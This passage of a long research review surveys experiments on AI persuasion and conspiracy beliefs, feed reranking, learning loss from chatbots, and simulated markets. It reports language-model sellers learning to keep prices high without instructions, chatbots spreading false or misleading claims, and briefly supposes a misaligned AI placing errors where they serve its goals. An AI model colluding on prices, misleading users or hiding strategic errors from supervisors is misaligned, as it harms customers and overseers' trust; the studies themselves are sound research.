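The 30% rows are more plausible for the assistants people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so a company that controlled a popular assistant would not have to persuade anyone to start talking to it. But if the assistant argued for one candidate in conversations with 3 million voters, it would be hard to keep that secret. A slight slant in its answers would be harder to notice, but the experiments did not test whether a slight slant persuades people as well as open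 argument does.

### Believing falsehoods

More persuasive chatbots tend to be less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims and rated 81% as accurate. But when they told the newer GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that an AI with every setting chosen for persuasion would move people 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones, even though all had instructions to stay factual.

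The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason people change their minds. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. AI can therefore change opinions without deceiving anyone, and a ban on false claims would leave most of its persuasive power intact.

These experiments measured opinions, not whether people believed the false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested belief directly with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the AI argued either for it or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

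| AI model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The first two rows show no advantage for the truth, and GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. Instructing the model to be accurate helped a great deal, partly because it then sometimes refused to argue for the theory. But the model still raised belief by 4.6 points, because a chatbot can mislead people with true statements. For example, it might make an unrelated cover-up sound more likely by mentioning that the US government once ran secret drug experiments.

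The researchers also tried OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which mostly ignored the instruction to promote conspiracy theories and argued against them. Belief fell by 14 points even among people whose chatbot was supposed to raise it. Companies can evidently build models that resist this kind of misuse, though the other three had not. Newer models have come out, so these results are weak evidence of how often today's models would refuse.

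False beliefs spread when people share them, and here the truth did have an advantage. Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the proportion of participants willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 argued for it, the proportion rose by less than 9 points, which could have been due to chance. The posts were hypothetical because the researchers did not want to spread conspiracy theories, but people may be similarly cautious about what they share in real life.

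False beliefs created this way were also easy to reverse, at least immediately. When a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. But on a real platform, most people who talked to a deceptive chatbot would never receive a correction.

### Correcting falsehoods

The best-known evidence that AI can help comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). People who believed a conspiracy theory explained why, and GPT-4 Turbo answered their particular reasons with evidence. A comparison group talked with the AI about something else. Belief fell by about 20% of its starting level, so a typical person who began at 80 would end at around 64. The effect lasted at least two months.

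In 2026, the journal Science warned readers about errors in the study's data. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and that a coding mistake had added stray rows to the public dataset. The finding looks solid despite these errors. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses, and the effect was still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had also reproduced the result in two experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

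Later experiments suggest that the evidence is what persuades people. *Just the facts* reports a test of eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, in which the effect persisted despite most of the changes. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, which covers 955 people, the effect also persisted when participants thought they were talking to a human.

Conspiracy theories about recent events are harder to debunk, when little evidence exists. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot try to debunk such theories within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both experiments, belief fell by about 7 points relative to people who talked with the chatbot about an unrelated subject.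 The chatbot outperformed a list of known facts by 5.6 points in the first experiment and 6.5 in the second.

It was less clear whether the benefits carried over to later events. After a second attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked with the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth would be hidden. But a similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment, about a mass shooting at a church, found no significant difference.

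Debunking has the same practical problem as persuasion. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that the main challenge is getting believers to talk with the chatbot. They can instead choose a chatbot that agrees with them, so the near-equal effects in the laboratory don't show which kind of chatbot would have more influence in public.

### Hating the other side

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2024) tested the third claim more directly, in an experiment with 1,256 users of X recruited during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to identify posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for antidemocratic acts. For a week, the extension moved these posts up in some participants' feeds and down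 in others'.

People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party than people with unaltered feeds, and people who saw more felt colder. Each shift was a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale. This is small, but it came from a week of ordinary scrolling, and feeds reach people who would never agree to discuss politics with a chatbot.

The AI in this experiment only changed which human posts people saw, which is evidence that AI can affect hostility without arguing for anything or inventing falsehoods. But the experiment does not show how much of America's existing hostility comes from feeds. The effect of a single week might grow, fade or level off over years, so researchers would have to compare people who had used different feeds for that long.

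AI can also help groups agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues trained a system, later known as the Habermas Machine, to mediate discussions of social and political issues. It collects each person's opinion, drafts a statement the group might accept, and revises it in response to their criticism. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports that the 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Many participants' views also moved closer together.

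However, two people can agree on a statement about immigration and still dislike each other. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate, which a machine that drafts the compromise could leave out. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay on the system, notes that researchers have speculated a lot about AI's usefulness in deliberation but have tested it relatively little.

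False beliefs and hostility can also be connected. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* describes an experiment with 1,224 Americans who believed such a theory. A chatbot that debunked the theory also improved attitudes towards Jews among people who had started with unfavourable ones. If removing a falsehood can reduce hostility, spreading one might increase it. But many people dislike a rival party for reasons unrelated to conspiracy theories, and correcting false beliefs would not reduce that dislike.

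### Coordinated accounts

Most of these experiments paired one person with one AI system. Some researchers are more worried about thousands of AI accounts working together. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that such swarms could imitate how people behave in online communities and adapt to responses. A fringe opinion could then appear to have wide support. If people take their cues from what others seem to think, a swarm could influence readers who would ignore a single chatbot.

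This is an argument, not an experimental result, and Schroeder and colleagues say that the impact is not predetermined. An experiment could test it by putting people into artificial online communities where a position is argued by one AI account, by 20 working separately, or by 20 that coordinate. If the last two had the same effect, the danger would come from the number of accounts rather than from coordination. Platforms could then concentrate on limiting fake accounts instead of detecting cooperation between them.

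Defenders could also run large numbers of accounts. They might have an advantage, given the finding that people are more willing to share corrections than conspiracy theories, but only if readers engage with both sides.

### From changed answers to conflict

Nearly all the effects in these experiments are changes in what people told researchers. After the conversation, Lin and colleagues asked Americans how they felt about Harris and Trump, but not whether they had become more hostile to the candidates' supporters. A voter who switches parties doesn't necessarily make the country more divided, and might make it less so.

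Costello, Rabb and colleagues asked about political violence in the Kirk experiment. The debunking conversation reduced belief in conspiracy theories but had no effect on support for violence. That support was already so low, at around 12 points on average, that it had little room to fall, so the result can't show whether conspiracy belief and support for violence are connected.

An average is also a poor measure of the risk of violence, because a few people can commit it. Suppose one adult in 10,000 is prepared to attack a political opponent. The Kirk experiment had 1,042 participants, so there is about a 90% chance that it included no such person. A country with 250 million adults would have 25,000 of them. If AI doubled that number, an experiment of this size would almost certainly not detect the increase.

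Riots also depend on groups, because some people join only when they see others in the street. An experiment that treats each participant separately can't capture this. Researchers could instead choose some cities at random, reduce hostile posts in local feeds for several months, and compare threats and attacks with those in other cities. Deliberately increasing hostile posts would be unethical, but reducing them would also test whether they contribute to threats and attacks. Attacks are rare, so the researchers would need many cities and the cooperation of a large platform.

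## Trials of learning, skill and reasoning with AI

Experiments on cognitive decline measure what people can do after working with an AI system, whereas experiments on persuasion measure what people believe after talking to one. In these studies, decline means that people perform worse once the tool is taken away, learn less while using it, or check its answers less carefully. It does not mean dementia or a fall in intelligence.

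Researchers need random assignment because everyday comparisons are misleading. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes students who scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than on supervised exams where they couldn't. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so the gap doesn't show how AI affected the students.

### Better with the tool, worse without it

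*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost, nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a tutoring version that gave hints but not answers, and some without AI. All then took a test without AI.

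KQED reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on the test. Students with the tutoring version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI. The table applies these percentages to an imaginary student who, without AI, would get 30 out of 100 on both the practice and the test.

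| How the student practises | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 30 | 30 |
| With the ordinary chatbot | 44 | 25 |
| With the tutoring version | 68 | 30 |

The practice score measures the student and the chatbot together, while the test score measures the student alone. Copying an answer raises the practice score but deprives the student of practice, which lowers the test score. Practice scores were a poor guide to learning even with the tutoring version, which more than doubled them without improving test scores. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they had learned.

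### Programmers learning something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss among working adults. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half could consult GPT-4o, which would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that could be due to chance. However, everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

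The groups differed most on debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. The researchers also watched screen recordings to see how people used the AI.

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
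| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking AI to find or fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged 69%, about the same as programmers without AI. So it seems possible to use AI without learning less. But the programmers chose their own approach, and the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions. The highest score in the table also comes from only two people.

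### Giving up sooner

In these two trials, people who used AI may simply have missed some practice. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) also looked for an effect on effort. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three trials. In the first, participants solved 15 fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar until it disappeared without warning after the 12th. Participants could skip any problem without losing money, so skipping was a measure of their willingness to keep trying. The table covers the last three problems in each trial, which everyone did without AI.

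| Trial | People analysed | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with AI could get those answers from the chatbot. This removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second trial, they screened people with a short pretest that everyone took without AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

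In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. This suggests that hints are safer, but people again chose how to use the AI. The 12% who said they had ignored it solved 89%, more than the 77% in the group that never had it. Both groups had worked alone, so those who ignored the AI were probably already better at fractions or more motivated, although the pretest of three easy problems showed no significant difference. People who asked for hints may have had a similar advantage over those who asked for answers.

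People who had asked for answers also did 11 points worse on the final problems than on their own pretest, while the group without AI did 1 point better. People rarely forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes, so they were probably making less effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI's speed makes unaided work feel harder by comparison, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Participants may also simply have been annoyed to lose a helper and had no financial reason to continue. In the second trial, the group without AI lost a sidebar too, but it contained only solutions they had already seen.

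### Accepting wrong answers

AI advice can also make people less willing to admit they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. Failing to recognise ignorance could do more damage than ignorance alone, because people who know they don't have the answer can look it up or ask an expert.

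Some people may be more vulnerable to persuasion by AI than others. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion helped predict who would be persuaded, and the clearest link was with enjoying effortful thinking less. But the relationship was weak. The overall score reliably predicted persuasion in only one of the three experiments, though it also did so when the researchers pooled all three.

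It would be a sign of decline if people checked answers less after months of using AI than similar people who had not used it. Accepting a wrong answer is not necessarily such a sign, since people also believe confident friends and unreliable websites.

### The brain-recording study

The most famous study in this field provides less evidence of cognitive decline than its reputation suggests. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people from Boston-area universities to write short essays, with 20 minutes for each. One group used ChatGPT, another used Google, and the third had no tools. The researchers recorded electrical activity in participants' brains with electrodes and used it to estimate how strongly different regions were connected. These connections were weakest in the ChatGPT group.

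None of the 18 ChatGPT users could correctly quote a sentence from their own essay after the first session, but 14 could after the second and 12 after the third, when they knew the question was coming. Most were evidently still able to remember text but had not tried to the first time.

The claim of a lasting effect depends on a fourth session, in which nine former ChatGPT users wrote without tools and nine people who had written without tools used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users had weaker brain connectivity than the unaided writers had shown in their third session. But by then the unaided writers had already practised twice, and in their first session their connectivity had been lower than that of the former ChatGPT users. The result therefore fits a lack of practice at least as well as it fits lasting harm.

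In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that it needed about 159 participants. They also found that the fourth session's quotation results are reported in opposite directions in two places, and that it is unclear how the results were corrected for up to 1,000 statistical tests. With that many tests, some differences will look significant by chance.

Even a reliable difference would be hard to interpret, because stronger connectivity can mean deeper engagement, inefficient thinking or mental overload. Kosmyna makes this point herself in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, and says the study did not show "dumbness in the brain". The neuroscientist Adam Green adds that people in the fourth session were rewriting an earlier essay, which may use the brain differently from writing about a new topic.

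### AI tutors that helped

Other trials found that AI improved learning. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested a custom AI tutor on 194 physics students at Harvard. Over two weeks, each student learned one topic from the tutor and another in a class where students worked on problems and received feedback. They learned significantly more from the tutor, in less time. Miller told the Harvard Gazette that the course was already very well taught, which would make this a demanding comparison.

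According to KQED, the tutor encouraged students to try a problem before it revealed the answer, and drew on feedback notes that Kestin had prepared for class. The ordinary chatbot in the Turkish trial let students skip that effort, which probably explains why the tutor helped and the chatbot did harm. The best evidence for this comes from Bastani and colleagues, because they assigned the answer-giving and hint-giving versions at random. In the studies by Shen and Tamkin and by Liu and colleagues, people chose how to use the AI.

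However, the Turkish tutoring version, which withheld answers, avoided the loss but produced no gain over practising alone. The Harvard tutor introduced new material in place of a class, while the Turkish chatbots helped with practice that students could have done by themselves. An AI tutor can let each student work at their own pace, which is hard in a class, but this matters less if students would otherwise practise alone.

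Later trials also found benefits. Brookings reviews four recent randomised trials of tutoring platforms and concludes that AI can help such platforms improve learning. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describes two trials in which AI improved results in live mathematics tutoring by text. One, by Google and the company Eedi Labs, involved 165 students aged 13 to 15. Human tutors approved or edited the AI's replies before students saw them, so the trial tested AI under close supervision.

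Liu and colleagues worry that AI could do the most harm to students with fewer academic resources. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* gives some reason for hope. It found that an AI mentor could help socioeconomically disadvantaged students manage their own learning when its rules prohibited it from giving answers. But a student who gets only hints from a school's tutor can open an ordinary chatbot in another window. Liu and colleagues therefore doubt that special tutoring modes will solve the problem, and want developers to train AI systems to consider users' long-term abilities.

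### Testing people without a tool they will keep

Most people will continue to have access to AI, so it may not matter how well they work without it. Schools let students use calculators even though this makes them slower at long division. If people do better work with AI and never have to give it up, researchers who test them without it could mistake a sensible division of labour for a decline.

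In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of participants in the group without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% still did, despite stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to enforce the rule.

The objection is strongest for skills that people need only to produce the answer. Shen and Tamkin partly accepted it by leaving code-writing questions out of their quiz, because a programmer can easily look up the exact wording of a command. They instead tested debugging, code reading and concepts, which people need to supervise AI-written code. Liu and colleagues add that people need some simple skills to learn harder ones. A calculator can add fractions, but a child who never learns how fractions work will struggle with algebra.

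Suppose an AI system solves 98 of 100 problems correctly. A skilled user notices and corrects half of its errors, while someone who has relied on AI for years corrects only a quarter. The skilled user gets 99 correct answers and the other user gets 98.5. Both do far better than the people who worked without AI in Liu and colleagues' first trial, so having the tool affects the score much more than the loss of skill, which lowers it by only half a point. But the remaining errors rise by half, from 1 to 1.5 per 100. That increase could matter a great deal if the problems were medicine doses, though it would hardly matter for homework.

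High average accuracy is also less reassuring if the AI system is misaligned, because its errors might be concentrated where they serve its goals. Human supervisors would then need the skill to catch a few important errors, even if they rarely needed that skill for ordinary work.

Researchers could test this directly by planting errors in the AI's answers and letting all participants use it during the test. If people who had relied on the AI caught as many errors as those who had practised without it, the case for a harmful decline would be much weaker, at least for that task.

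### From minutes to years

The trials are also short. Participants spent about 15 minutes in each of Liu and colleagues' experiments and about an hour in Shen and Tamkin's. Kosmyna and colleagues' study lasted four months, but even people who attended every session wrote for only 80 minutes in total. Most participants were students or people who signed up online for paid research.

Multiplying these effects by years of use would be a mistake. If every 15-minute session reduced the share of fraction problems people could solve by another 6 points, someone who began at 77% could solve none after 13 sessions. The effect must therefore fade between sessions or level off, but these experiments can't show which, or how large the remaining loss would be.

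Some longer studies suggest that part of the loss lasts. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework later remembered less of it. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with teaching software over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. The analysis was not a randomised trial, so other changes in those years may have contributed. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools results from many studies, found no significant difference between shorter and longer periods of AI use.

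Most of these trials also measure skills that people failed to gain rather than skills they lost. Shen and Tamkin cite research on consultants without technical training who could do data science with AI but not once it was gone. They had never had those abilities without the AI. Finding out whether doctors and other experienced workers lose skills they already have requires evidence from their workplaces.

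## Simulated markets with trading and pricing algorithms

Markets are harder to run experiments on than classrooms. Companies keep their pricing and trading programs secret, crashes like the one in May 2010 are rare, and researchers could not get permission to cause one. Researchers therefore build artificial markets and fill them with programs whose every decision they can record.

These simulations cover two dangers, collusion and disorder, which have very different effects. Collusion between programs keeps prices steady but too high, so customers overpay while the market keeps working. Disorder requires many traders to move in the same direction, and usually a fall in prices that causes more selling.

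### How programs learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can learn to collude without instructions to do so. In their main experiment, two programs sold similar products and repeated the same steps many times:

1. Each program chooses one of 15 prices.
2. Simulated customers buy from one seller or from neither.
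3. Each program sees both prices and its own profit, and updates a score for the price it chose.
4. In the next round, it usually chooses the price with the highest score but sometimes tries a random one. Random choices become rarer over time.

The scores depend on what both sellers charged in the previous round, so a program can learn to respond to a rival's price cut. The updating rule, called Q-learning, is:

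new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next round)

Here α is the weight the program gives to new experience, and δ is the weight it gives to future profit. Calvano and colleagues mostly set α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95.

A small example shows why high prices can last. It uses their demand formula, with 1,000 potential customers a day and products that cost $1 each to supply.

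| Prices | Seller A's daily profit | Seller B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $223 | $223 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $337 | $337 |
| A charges $1.66, B charges $1.92 | $412 | $201 |

The competitive price is $1.47, because neither seller can then earn more by changing its price alone. Joint profit is highest when both sellers charge $1.92. From there, A could gain $75 for one day by cutting its price to $1.66. But if both sellers charge $1.47 the next day, A earns $114 less that day than if both had stayed at $1.92. One day of this punishment outweighs the gain unless A values tomorrow's profit at less than about two-thirds of today's.

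The programs learned a milder but longer version of this punishment. Across a wide range of settings, they earned 70% to 90% of the possible extra profit, which would be about $303 to $326 a day in the example. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price too, and prices usually took five to seven rounds to recover. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut did not raise that program's profit.

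When the researchers removed the programs' memory or made them short-sighted, so that punishment could not work, most of the extra profit disappeared. This suggests that the high prices depended mostly on the threat of punishment, rather than on the programs having learned badly.

The main objection is that learning takes too long. At one typical setting, the programs needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle down, or 16 years if prices change every ten minutes. Companies could train their programs in a simulation first, but each program learns to cooperate with a particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the extra profit fell from 85% of the maximum to about 20%. It then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, which could still mean many months in a real shop.

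### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had copies of GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in a similar market for 300 rounds, which is less than a year if prices change daily. Each copy received past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention cooperation.

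Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions. When the wording stressed profit, the sellers earned close to the maximum joint profit. When it also pointed out that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower. The overall result also held with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

Some of the plans mentioned avoiding price wars. Fish and colleagues tested whether such text affected prices by replacing a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war and rerunning the round. The price rose by about 4 cents on a product that cost $1, so such text can explain part of the high prices but probably not all of them.

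A shopkeeper could easily miss this kind of collusion because GPT-4, when the researchers asked, replied that it would not help form a cartel. Instructions that sound harmless could still lead it to overcharge customers.

Most of these experiments use nearly identical sellers, which makes cooperation easier. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the sellers, using versions of the DeepSeek-R1 model. "Patient" sellers had instructions to care about long-run profit.

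| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| One model with more price data than the other | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient model and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |

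Punishment does little to deter a short-sighted seller, and a seller that can't see its rival's past prices can't reliably punish a price cut. But differences between sellers don't reliably prevent collusion. The larger and smaller models colluded almost as well as two equal ones, with the larger one leading. Fish and colleagues also found that prices stayed high when the sellers used different algorithms.

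New competitors could help more. When Calvano and colleagues let an extra seller enter and leave at random, the programs' extra profit fell below 60% of the maximum, and cutting prices was profitable more often. High profits attract real companies, so they don't enter at random. Keppo and colleagues' result for five sellers suggests that prices could fall almost to the competitive level if enough companies enter. Collusion is therefore a bigger danger where entry is difficult, such as in a small town with two petrol stations.

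### A check on German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used this to look for an effect outside the laboratory. They didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in how stations set prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software became widely available.

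Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't. For example, a station with growing demand might buy the software and raise its prices. To address this, the researchers used adoption decisions made at each brand's headquarters, which should depend less on conditions at any one station.

Profit margins rose only at stations that had competitors. Assad and colleagues reported in a 2020 working paper that, in markets with two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did. On a margin of 10 cents a litre, that would add 2.8 cents to the price.

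If the software had only helped stations predict demand, stations without competitors should have benefited too. The pattern suggests weaker competition and is the best evidence that the laboratory results matter in practice. But it doesn't show that the programs learned to punish price cuts. Software with a fixed rule to match every cut immediately would also make cutting prices pointless. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, conclude only that the software may have softened competition.

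### Traders that hold back

In a financial market, informed traders can collude by placing smaller orders. A trader who knows that a share is worth more than its price can profit by buying it, but a large order raises the price and reveals the information to everyone else. Several informed traders can earn more in total if they all do this, although each would gain by ordering more than the others.

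Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated such a market with Q-learning programs as the informed traders. The programs learned to hold back in two ways, depending on the market:

- Where there was little random trading and many investors ignored news about the asset, the last price showed whether everyone had held back. After a large price movement, the programs traded aggressively for a while, which punished whoever had broken ranks.
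- In other markets, the programs held back because of a flaw in how they learned. If a large order lost money through bad luck, a program gave large orders a low score and rarely tried them again, so it never discovered its mistake.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the columnist Aaron Brown objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that these programs have no agreement or intent. He is right about the ordinary meaning, and the distinction matters in competition cases because courts generally look for communication or shared intent. It matters less to other investors because they lose money whether or not the programs' behavior counts as collusion.

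A more serious problem with the learning flaw as a prediction is that a fund that noticed its program was too timid could earn more by fixing it. Calvano and colleagues expect companies to drop programs that perform badly, and they don't count high profits that come from a failure to learn as collusion. Collusion sustained by punishment is harder to escape, because the punishment makes aggressive trading unprofitable.

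Both kinds of collusion make prices less informative, but neither makes them crash.

### Following the crowd

In February 2025, the US Federal Reserve's Michael Barr warned that generative AI could lead to herding and make markets more volatile, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). Herding means ignoring one's own information to copy other traders.

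Two Federal Reserve economists found less herding than this warning suggests. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 experiment, replacing its 32 finance professionals with four language models. The participants traded a simulated asset worth either 0 or 100. They received a private signal that was right 70% of the time and could see earlier trades.

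In the version below, traders with a signal knew that the asset's value had changed from 50, but the market maker who set the price did not. The price therefore adjusted slowly to new trades, and copying others could be profitable. Hansen and Lee also gave some models extra guidance on maximising profit.

| Share of decisions | People | AI models | AI models with profit guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
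| Followed their own signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Followed the crowd | 6% | 0% | 47% |

The models without guidance avoided herding largely because they overlooked useful evidence. In one case, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 if its signal was good and 30 if it was bad. Given the earlier trades, the correct values were 96 and 83, so buying was the better choice even with a bad signal.

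Banks would probably give their trading systems similar guidance, so the last column may be a better forecast of how those systems would behave. The column does not show that AI herds more than people do, because the professionals received no such guidance. The models' restraint also weakened easily. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell to 51%.

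Other simulations have produced bubbles. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), language models pushed an asset's price above its underlying value before the price fell back. This happened both when all the traders used the same model and when they used different ones. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found large differences in how models trade, so a result from one model may not apply to another.

### One model, many traders

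Traders can also trade in the same direction without copying each other. If many funds rely on the same few models, the same news could lead all of them to sell at once. Hansen and Lee treat this as a separate risk, which their experiment did not address.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to trade in 64 situations. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the asset's price and its true value, then compared what remained. It was more similar among more capable models. It was not clearly more similar between two models from the same company than between two from different companies, so using several suppliers might not make trading much more varied.

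The effect of this similarity follows from a standard formula for the variance of an average:

variance = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

N is the number of traders, σ² is the variance of one trader's remaining behaviour, and ρ is the average correlation between traders. Adding traders shrinks the first term but not the second. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and ρσ² at 0.010. Ten independent traders would reduce the variance to 0.002, but ten traders this similar would reduce it only to 0.011, and adding more could not bring it below 0.010.

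Similar behaviour among traders can make prices more accurate or less accurate. In a simulated market where the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and then dropped to 90, prices followed the value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every model received the same eight comments, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high, the average pricing error in a market with only language models rose to five to seven times the baseline.

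This was an extreme test because every trader saw the same false commentary in every round, with nothing to contradict it. The link between capability and similarity is also based on only seven models. The experiment still shows that individually competent traders can make a market worse if they all trust the same bad source.

### From similar decisions to a crash

A wrong price becomes a crash when falling prices trigger more selling. Many investors use stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level. Suppose ten funds each have one of these orders, each sale lowers the price by 1 point, and bad news takes the price from 100 to 97. If the funds chose 97, 94, 91 and so on, one fund sells, the price falls to 96 and the selling stops. If all ten chose 97, they all sell and the price falls to 87.

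*Agentic Trading* (2026) warns that similar models could cause this kind of simultaneous exit, but found no studies of how large numbers of AI agents affect a market. Experiments also haven't tested whether AI traders follow the crowd more in stressed markets, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). Results from calm markets, such as Hansen and Lee's, could therefore miss the behaviour that matters most in a crash.

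Real exchanges also have circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp fall. A pause would give other buyers time to notice that a share had become cheap, and could stop the chain of sales in the example well before 87. It would help less if most of those buyers used the same models and had read the same false report. Circuit breakers would not prevent collusion, because it doesn't cause the sharp fall that triggers them.

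## Incidents involving AI agents, robots and weapons

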